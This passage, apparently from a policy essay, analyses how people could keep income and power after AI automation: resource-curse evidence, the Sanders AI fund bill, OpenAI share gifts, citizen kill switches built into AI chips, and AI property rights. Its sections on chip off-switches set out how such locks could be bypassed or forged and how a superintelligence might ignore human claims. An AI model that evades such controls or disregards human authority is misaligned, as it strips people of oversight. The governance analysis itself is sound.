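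Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the relationship had changed. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did by 1949, so most of the two centuries provided little evidence about oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When they counted only countries that produced at least $500 worth per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold.

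They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new terms, and rulers could then use the money to lower taxes and reward their supporters.

Haber and Menaldo had also noted that most of the 53 resource-dependent countries they examined individually became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil democratized much more in the same period, so oil could still have held the others back. This is convincing for recent decades, though it depends on a short period and a limited number of oil states.

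Their explanation also implies that public ownership is a risky way to protect people from the intelligence curse. A state fund large enough to support everyone would give the government a huge income that did not depend on its citizens, much as nationalized oil did. If private companies kept the profits from AI, the government would at least have to bargain with them, although ordinary people might not benefit.

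The political effects of a resource windfall depend largely on the political system in place when the money arrives. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but tended to make autocracies more autocratic, except where autocrats were already firmly in control.

Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that managed oil wealth well. It already had stable elections and a capable civil service when companies discovered large oil fields there in 1969. By 2025 its fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway pays no dividend. Its government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, roughly $9,000 per person, on public services and other parts of the budget. Unlike Alaska's constitution, Norway's does not protect the fund,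 and parliament could spend more of it in any budget, but an agreement among the main parties to limit spending has generally held since 2001.

Norway's experience is less informative about what would happen if the government no longer needed people, because the Norwegian government still does. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and consumer spending, and Norwegians staff the army and the ministries. Under full automation, a democracy could start with equally good institutions and stop needing its citizens' taxes and labor at the same time.

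### Pensioners as a precedent

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Philip Trammell and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, suggest it may be too fatalistic to fear that governments will abandon people without valuable labor. They point out that nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly, disabled and very poor people. Public pensions alone cost rich countries about 8 percent of national output on average.

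Trammell and Ho also explain how such support could last. If one rich person evades tax, the others pay for the courts and officials who make him comply. Each keeps paying because the same system would punish anyone who stopped. This works even if the recipients aren't productive. But Trammell and Ho acknowledge that people may reasonably want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

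Pensioners are a weaker precedent than the amount spent on them suggests. They have political influence. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Most pensioners also worked and paid contributions, so other voters feel they earned their pensions. Younger workers support the system partly because they expect to use it themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents.

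In the United States, a work history seems to affect how generously people are supported. Retired workers receive an average of about $2,070 a month from Social Security. Supplemental Security Income, a program for elderly and disabled people with little money, does not require a work record, but its basic federal payment is at most $994 a month for one person. Recipients generally cannot have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that dates from 1989. A generation that had never worked might get support on terms like these rather than those of Social Security.

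Payments to the elderly can be cut too. In 2003, Governor Frank Murkowski vetoed funding for Alaska's longevity bonus, a monthly payment to older residents, even though a statute required the payments. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld his veto and later relied on that decision to uphold Walker's.

Democracies have for generations supported disabled people who have never been able to work, which is some precedent for supporting people whose labor is no longer needed. Taxpayers may do this out of compassion, or because they know that they or their children could become disabled. Compassion could survive full automation, but people who owned enough machines to be secure for life would worry less about needing help.

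### What would keep the payments coming

Under full automation, nearly everyone would depend on the dividend, so its recipients would be a large majority of voters as long as elections still decided who governed. They would also care about it far more than Alaskans do now. A worker who earns $60,000 can tolerate losing $2,800, but someone with no other income could not tolerate losing most of the dividend. So the small payments in Alaska are weak evidence that voters would accept deep cuts to a dividend they lived on.

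If the government paid the dividend from taxes, the owners of the machines would have a reason to fight the tax every year, and some could move their machines abroad. A public fund that already owned shares would avoid much of this conflict, but only if politicians could not divert its income.

Alaska could have reduced that danger by making the payment automatic. In 2021 Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment that would have reserved half of the yearly withdrawal for dividends, but the legislature did not adopt it. Half of the $3.8 billion withdrawal in the year to June 2026 would have paid about $3,060 to each of 620,000 people. The state would then have had to cut services, raise taxes or use its savings. A constitutional guarantee would be more valuable to people without wages, but it would make moving money to hospitals or disaster relief harder in an emergency.

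Any guarantee would still need an enforcer. Alaska's officials obey its courts, and voters can remove a governor who cuts the dividend, but a ruler with decisive AI could ignore both courts and voters. He might keep paying citizens because he cared about them or felt bound by the law, and economic growth could make this easier. Paying every American $30,000 a year would take about a third of the country's current output, but only about 3 percent if output were ten times as large. However, Alaska's lawmakers paid a small dividend even when they had extra money, because they preferred to spend it on something else.

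## Plans to give the public shares in AI companies

Alaska started its fund with money from state-owned oil, but the leading American AI companies belong to private investors. A public fund could get shares in them only by taxing the companies, accepting gifts or buying in the market. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, all supported some form of public ownership but disagreed about how much the public should own and how it should get the shares.

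### Altman's yearly tax in shares

Altman had proposed a far larger transfer in 2021. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* described an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5 percent of its value, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the cash and shares.

Altman assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and land, worth about $30 trillion, would double in value within a decade. The tax would then bring in $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected the tax to lower land prices, so he put the payment at about $13,500. The original shareholders would lose 2.5 percent of their remaining stake each year, which adds up to half of the original stake after about 27 years.

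People could spend their payments, but courts would not enforce a sale of future ones, so nobody could sell a lifetime of payments at 18. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to cap the tax rate, because he worried that voters would keep raising it. A constitutional minimum rate would protect recipients too, which Alaska's dividend formula has failed to do.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 percent of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100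 million. An investor with 10 million of the original shares would keep them but own 5 percent of the company instead of 10 percent. A founder whose special shares carried 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would keep the fund's stake from shrinking as the company grew, the way an ordinary shareholder's can.

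AI companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days, and the two parts could not share directors or run joint ventures. This would be extremely fast for a company like Google. AT&T took about two years to carry out its court-ordered breakup in the 1980s.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members, subject to Senate approval, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

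Half the votes would be enough to block a merger and, because many small shareholders never vote, usually to win board elections too. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will might gain practical control of nearly every large AI company.

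A company could not refuse by citing its charter, because the bill overrides any charter limit on issuing shares. If it underpaid, the fund's stake would rise to 60 percent. Moving its legal home abroad generally would not exempt it while its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in the new country. These rules depend on courts that can reach the company's share register and data centers, and a company with decisive AI could ignore them.

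The public has less protection against the government. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus costs, but no one would have a right to a payment. Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of payments, or spend none of it. A later Congress could also repeal the act and sell the shares. In Alaska, the legislature needs a constitutional amendment to spend the principal of the state's fund.

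### What $7 trillion would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders estimated that his proposed $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund could at first pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An annual payout of five percent would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, if Congress spent none of it on services. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) mistakenly gave the yearly payment as a monthly one.

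Americans earn about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, or $38,000 per resident, so the payment would replace less than 3 percent of their pay. To replace all of it with a 5 percent payout, the fund would have to be worth $260 trillion, which is 37 times its starting value and more than everything American households own today. The fund would reach that size in about 38 years if it grew by 10 percent a year after payouts, or in 14 years at 30 percent. Paying each resident $16,000 a year, roughly the federal poverty line for someone living alone, would require a fund of about $110 trillion.

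Even the first $1,000 would be hard to pay in cash. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from company dividends. But many of the most valuable AI companies are not profitable, as Munis (2026) points out in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. If the companies paid 1 percent of their value in dividends, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $205 per person. Other shareholders would get the same dividends, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, roughly what all S&P 500 companies pay now.

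The commission could sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 18 percent in twenty years, and the public would lose most of its votes.

### Gifts from the companies

OpenAI would prefer to give shares voluntarily. According to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake, and it might donate shares to start the fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026).

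Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* reported that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. A 5 percent annual payout would be $2.1 billion, or about $6 per American. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5 percent, the payment would be about $100. A 5 percent gift would equal only two years of the tax Altman proposed in 2021. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he supported public ownership but not a 50 percent stake.

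OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had earlier raised the idea of national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Sanders quotes that passage in support of his bill. But Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the talks.

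Trump told reporters in June that public stakes in AI companies could create "a partnership with the American public". The stakes would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). His administration had already acquired shares in more than a dozen companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

In its deal with Intel, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If OpenAI gave the public shares on similar terms, the public would have a right to income but almost no control. OpenAI might also be able to shrink the public's stake by issuing shares to other people. Unless Congress passed a law to govern the fund, the administration could probably sell the shares whenever it wanted.

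Other shareholders might also try to cancel the gift of shares. An Intel shareholder has sued the company's board, the Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to undo the government's stake. Fortune (2026) warned that if the lawsuit succeeds, investors will have to ask how durable the government's other holdings are.

### Accounts in people's own names

Trump's advisers disagreed about where to put any AI shares. Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Bessent wanted to use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as investment accounts for children. The government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028, and families and employers can add money for any child. The money generally stays in the account until the child turns 18.

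Putting OpenAI's 5 percent into these accounts would give each American under 18 nearly $600 and adults nothing. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because during childhood the accounts can hold only low-cost funds that track a broad index of American shares.

Money in a child's own account would be harder for the government to take back than a yearly payment, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. But the child could start withdrawing it at 18, despite taxes and penalties on many early withdrawals. Those with no other income would probably sell first, and they would then own nothing when their jobs disappeared, much like the Native American families who sold their allotments.

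| Plan | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Who could sell or cancel them | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | Adult citizens | Not specified | Citizens could sell; Congress could end the tax | It owes unpaid tax |
| Sanders bill | A Treasury trust fund | The commission | The commission could sell; Congress could repeal the act | The stake rises to 60% |
| OpenAI gift | The federal government | Not settled | The administration, Congress or a court | No penalty |
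| Trump Accounts | Index funds, for children | Fund managers | Owners could sell from 18 | No penalty |

Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament, argued in his book *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024) for a British sovereign wealth fund and for universal basic capital, a policy of giving every person income-earning assets of their own. A British fund would have to buy most of its AI shares at market prices, because most of the largest AI companies are American. Parliament could later take back even individually owned assets with an ordinary law, because a parliamentary majority can change any part of Britain's constitution.

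### After the midterm elections

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. Sanders was the only sponsor of his bill, and its last recorded action was referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call (2026) had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. This helps the prospects for some form of public ownership more than it helps the bill itself. The bill expires with the current Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. It would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Budget reconciliation needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules would probably force Sanders to drop parts that are not mainly about money, such as the breakup of companies. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump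 turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals as they looked ahead to the 2028 election.

Trump could accept a gift of shares without waiting for the new Congress. But the White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also moving toward stock market listings. A listing would bring in many new shareholders, some of whom might object to giving away part of the company.

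Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, equal to about £7 per person. The fund is meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI and does not pay a dividend.

### Whether the tax is expropriation

The Sanders bill would take half of the owners' claims and pay them nothing, which is expropriation under the usual definition. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said he was no fan of "arbitrary confiscations of wealth" but understood why the idea also appealed to many people on the right, Gizmodo reported.

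Sanders replies that the companies took from the public first. According to the bill's findings, AI is a product of humanity's books, art, journalism and computer code, which companies used without permission or payment. This is a good argument for making AI developers pay something, but it does not explain why they should pay exactly half, or why a company that makes chips or robots should pay as much as one that trained a model on other people's books.

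Ordinary taxes also take part of a company's earnings without compensation. Owning half of a company's shares, without voting rights, would bring the government about as much as a 50 percent tax on everything the company paid its owners. The Sanders tax goes further because it also takes half the votes. But AI companies are better placed to resist it than most groups that have lost property to the state. Sanders complains that they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who want to regulate them.

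The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They could argue that the government was taking private property without compensation, or that it was taxing property itself, which the Constitution allows only if each state pays in proportion to its population. The bill calls the tax an excise on "AI activity", perhaps to avoid that rule.

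The tax could also discourage investment. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors and gives the fund an equal number of new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of it, the new investors own $10 billion, and the older private owners own $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Every dollar the company raises therefore costs the older owners 50 cents. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to invest less.

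Critics interviewed by The Center Square warned that AI companies would move abroad. Moving would be a less effective way to escape a public stake than a yearly tax on capital, because the fund would also own half of any foreign subsidiary. But the bill could not stop investors from backing new companies in other countries. Investors might also fear a second tax, since a government that had taken half of a company could later take the rest, and the bill contains no credible commitment not to do so.

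### A regulator that owns the companies

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of an OpenAI model. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests AI companies may want insurance against regulation. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations mentions winning over Trump and securing government contracts as other possible motives.

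In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the Sanders bill would give the government a reason to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still do so with other money.

Voters would have the same conflict of interest as the government. Suppose a safety rule lowers the value of AI companies by 10 percent. At first this would cut each person's payment by about $100 a year, which most people might accept for protection against a serious accident. If the fund had grown enough to replace wages, the same rule would cut the payment by $3,800 a year, and people with no other income might oppose it.

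Sanders wants government directors to be able to slow AI down, but the American Action Forum fears they would restrain the companies too much and slow the development of new products. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. Public directors could learn about a dangerous model before the public did and vote to delay it. They would be most likely to vote for a delay while the payments were small.

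Selling all the shares would not remove the conflict entirely, because governments also collect taxes from AI companies and want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Norway reduces the conflict by investing its fund only abroad, so it does not regulate most of the companies it holds shares in. An American fund could do the same only by giving up its shares in American companies, which are the shares the plans are meant to give the public.

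### What happens if share prices fall

The $7 trillion estimate depends on prices that may not last. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, both of which ended in crashes. The Nasdaq stock index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. A similar fall would cut the payment from about $1,020 to $225. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, so people would soon notice the loss.

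Passing the bill could lower the companies' share prices, because their directors could then put other goals ahead of profit. If the companies lost 30 percent of their value, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and pay about $700 per person.

Sanders replied that the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." This is true of the initial transfer, but a crash could still ruin a family that had given up work or taken out a mortgage because it expected the payment. The government's tax revenue would probably fall at the same time.

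A fund of AI shares would act as insurance against losing one's job to AI. If AI replaced most workers, the companies that sold it might be worth much more, and the fund's payments would then rise when people needed them most. If AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped, share prices would fall, but most people would still have their wages.

This insurance fails if AI replaces workers but earns little for its makers. Competition could make AI so cheap that the profits go to the businesses that use it or to the owners of land and power plants. The Sanders fund would hold few of those assets. The blogger Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. Those funds also turned oil money into many other kinds of assets, while the Sanders fund would start with only AI shares. Altman's 2021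 plan would be safer in this respect because it would tax every large company and all private land.

The Sanders fund would have one advantage over an index fund. It would receive half of a new AI company as soon as the company passed $200 million in receipts, even if its shares were not for sale to the public.

### People outside the United States

The Sanders bill states that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but it would fund benefits only for people in the United States, about 4 percent of humanity. OpenAI's proposal is also for citizens, and the $1,000 deposits in Trump Accounts are for American children. Yet people around the world wrote the books and code that AI companies used to train their models, and their jobs are also at risk.

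Many foreign investors would lose money under the Sanders bill. They own nearly a fifth of American stock, and if they own a similar share of the AI companies, the tax would take more than $1 trillion from them. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, would lose half its stake in Nvidia and the other companies covered by the bill. Foreign governments might retaliate against American investors.

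Supporters can reply that every country taxes and spends mainly for its own residents, and that other governments are free to create their own funds. This is reasonable for France or Japan, but most countries have no leading AI companies to tax. To pay each resident $1,000 a year from a 5 percent payout, Britain would need about $1.4 trillion in shares, more than a third of its yearly output, and poorer countries could afford far less.

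The United States could instead share the payment with the rest of the world. Divided equally among everyone, $350 billion would come to about $42 per person a year. Most Americans would lose a small part of their income, while people in countries where incomes are a few hundred dollars a year would gain a lot but have no vote in American elections.

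## Plans to give citizens direct control of machines

Under all the plans for public shares in AI companies, other people would still operate the machines. Citizens might receive payments or help choose directors, but they could not turn off a data center. In June 2026 Trammell and Ho ranked policies by how much control over capital each gives people. The highest-ranked policy would let every citizen shut down some of the machines.

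### Five degrees of control

Philanthropy gives people the least control. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who value each other's cooperation and, by custom, refuse to cooperate with any owner who does not give money to the rest of the population each year. The gifts could continue for a long time without any law, but the owners could agree to stop. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

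A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, gives people somewhat more control because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. But those politicians have power only over companies that do business in their country. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the companies move. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, so they vote and receive dividends directly instead of through the government.

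The order of these last two is debatable. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratically run fund with a large block of votes might influence companies more than millions of separate shareholders could. A fund protects people better against the companies than individual shares do, but less well against their own government.

The final step is universal basic capital with what Trammell and Ho call kill switches. Each citizen would own particular equipment or buildings, fitted with a device that would let the owner direct, shut down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. They include it mainly to show how far direct control could go.

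### Why not give people cash

People with a basic income could buy shares or a farm themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still give them control directly. First, people might save too little or invest badly because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Second, concentrated ownership could harm everyone else, since a few people with self-replicating drones might dominate the rest. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects the owners' neighbors too. Third, some things are easier to do collectively. A fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot, and a government could fit switches to machines faster than millions of small shareholders could by asking for them.

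The danger of concentrated ownership is the best of these arguments for off switches, because it applies even to people who manage their money well. Stopping one machine in a million achieves almost nothing, so an owner who needed money might sell the right to stop it for $100. In the early 1990s, many Russians sold the vouchers that entitled them to shares in state companies for similarly small sums. At $100 each, 500,000 of the million switches would cost $50 million, which is very little for someone who wanted to control an economy.

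### A strike by machine owners

Trammell and Ho compare off switches to strikes. The Industrial Revolution brought workers together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them literate. Both changes made it easier for workers to organize and demand the vote. People whose labor was no longer needed could switch off machines instead of striking.

Direct control would restore some of the value of the owners' cooperation in the seizure condition. A switch that destroyed the machine would also make it less attractive to take. After automation, the restraints on seizing an asset worth 100 came to only 21. If a seized machine had an 80 percent chance of stopping for good, it would be worth 20 to the taker, which is less than 21, so the owners' claim would hold.

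Suppose a million people each own a machine that produces one millionth of a country's output. If a few hundred owners went on strike by stopping their machines, the effect on national figures would look like ordinary breakdowns. If the other machines could make up for a 5 percent loss by running longer, output would not fall until more than 50,000 owners had joined the strike. A strike by 200,000 owners would cut output by about 15 percent. But the government could immediately trace each idle machine to its owner, so it might punish the first few hundred strikers before the others joined.

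It could also replace the idle machines. If the remaining machines can build more, output recovers as the stock grows. The table shows how long this takes if there is no spare capacity.

| Owners who stop their machines | Stock grows 3% a year | Stock grows 30% a year | Stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 months | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 5 months | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 23 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |

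A strike by a tenth of the owners would therefore be a serious threat at today's growth rates, but only a temporary nuisance at the rates forecast for an automated future. Employers facing a labor strike could hire other workers, but they could not manufacture more workers the way an automated economy could manufacture more machines.

Even without a strike, owners would lose their bargaining power if new machines had no switches. If the number of machines grew 30 percent a year, the original machines would make up only 7 percent of the total after ten years. Citizens would have to keep receiving new machines to avoid this dilution.

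Some owners would have much more power than others, because switching off a chip factory or an electricity substation could idle many machines that depend on it. The switches for these facilities would be the most useful in a strike, but a government would also try to buy or disable them first.

Owners would also need a way to act together. Someone who lived on $30,000 a year from one machine would lose $2,500 for every month it stood idle, and might prefer to let others strike. A pledge that took effect only once 200,000 people had signed would reduce this problem, because nobody would lose income in a strike too small to matter.

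### Power from the ability to destroy

Trammell and Patel think steering technology to keep human labor necessary is hopeless, because rising wages would make replacing people more profitable. They argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which many people may have even when few are needed for production. Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be illegal today, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political obstacle, not a technological one. They hope people could keep enough of this power to demand a say in government, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare keeping this power to going to the gym, which people started doing when work no longer kept them fit.

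Limiting the damage in this way would be very hard. If one person in a million carried out such a threat each year, a country of 340 million would suffer 340 attacks a year. The most reckless people would have the most influence, and everyone else would have good reason to support a government that disarmed them.

Jan Kulveit, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that the power to destroy would not last either. Biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they would threaten a state less as machines took over its work. People can hurt each other much more easily than they can hurt a data center in orbit. If the threats did work, a large population moving around freely would become a liability that the state wanted to reduce. Kulveit also expects predictive policing to find dissenters before they act, and AI systems to coordinate better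 than rebels do. Mowshowitz finds this persuasive and adds that once people have no leverage, whatever they receive is charity, even if it comes from the government. He thinks the charity would be cheap in such a rich economy.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* concludes that orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, although they could match the cost of today's ground-based ones within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on schedule. Kulveit himself does not rule out violence in the short term.

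His reply is a stronger objection to violent threats than to off switches, because a switch inside a chip could work in orbit as well as on the ground and would stop a machine without killing anyone. But his point about liability applies to both, because a government that feared the switches would have a reason to remove them or to control the people who held them.

### What chips could do

The closest technical work is on controls for AI chips, which would also run the robots in an automated economy. Researchers have mostly designed these controls for governments that distrust each other, not for individual citizens.

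Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small locks into each chip. Each lock would block an essential operation unless it had recently received a digitally signed approval. The chip would stop by itself when the approvals ended, so a thief could not keep it running by blocking a shutdown signal from the owner. Several independent parties could share the power to approve, so no single party could keep the chip running.

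Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss giving groups of countries such a veto over each other's computing. They do not expect countries to use it often, but it would let those that had fallen behind in AI bargain with the leaders for a slowdown or for access to their technology. Citizens whose labor had lost its value would be in a similar position to these countries.

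Nobody has shown that this would work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways to control AI hardware, and classed shared approval of training runs as speculative, with no prototype, and off switches inside chips as still needing research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate for a related system, in which chips run only work that a verifier has approved, and puts it two to five years away. Neither assessment covers a system in which millions of citizens give approval.

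### Making switches that a ruler cannot defeat

A government that made the switches could build in a secret bypass. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of countries could each supply a separate component, so that a weakness in one would not defeat the whole device. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of the finished products. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly find one of 10,000. Sampling suits the purpose fairly well, because a ruler would need many unlocked machines to replace the locked ones. For a domestic system, opposition parties or foreign governments might choose some of the inspectors.

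If the holder of decisive AI could forge the owners' approvals, it could keep the machines running against the owners' wishes without needing a backdoor. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found suggest that whoever has the strongest AI may be the first to learn of a flaw. The companies promptly told the US government, but citizens' switches might be meant to restrain the government itself.

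Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, as Bitcoin does, so the same uncertainty applies to it. The signature check would be built into the circuit, so a serious flaw could mean replacing the chips. Newer methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no system in use was affected. Petrie recommends giving each chip several kinds of lock, including some that do not rely on cryptography. This would make forgery harder but would not stop a ruler from building new chips without locks or threatening the people who give the approvals.

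A control system could be worse than none if only some chips escape its controls. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country might secretly remove the controls from its own chips and then refuse to approve updates for everyone else's. A government that did this to its citizens could stop their machines while its own kept working.

### Accidents, extortion and hospitals

Machines that stop without approval would also stop by mistake. If a plant needed daily approval from all 100 of its owners, and each forgot once in 1,000 days, the plant would be idle about one day in ten. Petrie would make approvals last for days so that a broken connection did not stop the chips, and would keep backup copies of the keys because losing them all would disable the chips permanently.

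A veto for every owner would also invite extortion. Someone who lost $80 a day by stopping a substation could demand far more than that from a city without electricity. Requiring a majority of the 100 owners would prevent this and make bribery and accidental shutdowns less likely, but it would protect minorities less. A group that made up 2 percent of the population, spread evenly among the plants, would not have a majority at any of them. Like the Cherokee, its members would depend on other people to object when the government took their property.

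A ban on selling the switches would not stop a government or a company from pressuring the owners, as Hungary's government pressured its pension savers. A government could make food or housing payments depend on approving the machines. Secret voting would help, since nobody could prove how they had voted. But secret voting would require shared plants, because if each citizen owned an identifiable machine, everyone could see who had stopped theirs.

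A successful strike could also kill people by stopping hospitals, water pumps or food deliveries. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is usually too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and favors limits that slow only some of it. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing a small amount of computing, and perhaps some uses that the approvers have already judged safe. Exempting hospitals would make the owners' threat to strike less cruel and so easier to believe. But a government could call its police and army essential too, and if citizens accepted that, it could break the strike by force.

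### Before labor loses its value

Workers could demand switches most effectively while employers and governments still needed them, since they could refuse to work until they got them. Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two rival powers helps explain why waiting is risky. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each side and winning an unrestrained race be worth W. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Neither side gains by breaking it if

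W(1 − p)q < 1

With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the agreement holds if q is below 74 percent. A ruler who already had decisive AI would be almost certain to defeat the citizens, so q would be close to 1. The left side would then be about 1.35, so the ruler would do better by refusing or removing the switches.

Preparation would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure and limit their own use, and another four years for them to become common. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to ensure that all new chips have the controls. Petrie has proposed a faster version that changes the software on existing chips, but skilled attackers with physical access could defeat it more easily.

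A democratic government that controlled the machines and wanted to limit its own power could still give citizens switches after labor had lost its value. Rapid growth would help, because if the number of machines grew 30 percent a year, over half would be less than three years old. Trammell and Ho expect technology to keep creating new ways to distribute control, but warn that the politically feasible ones may start to disappear.

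## The proposal to let AI systems own property

Off switches would protect people only while a ruler could not run the economy without the machines those people can turn off. Another proposal assumes that AI systems are already stronger than human owners, and would let them earn wages and own property under the same laws as people. The aim is to give AI systems their own reason to respect human claims, since they too would lose something if property became insecure.

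### Why a superintelligence might ignore human titles

Some AI safety researchers think no property law could restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such an AI would kill everyone, compares making a human property claim to waving an "I OWN YOU" index card at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that ownership has not historically survived changes of this size. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks it is unwise to expect today's property rights to last even if humans survive.

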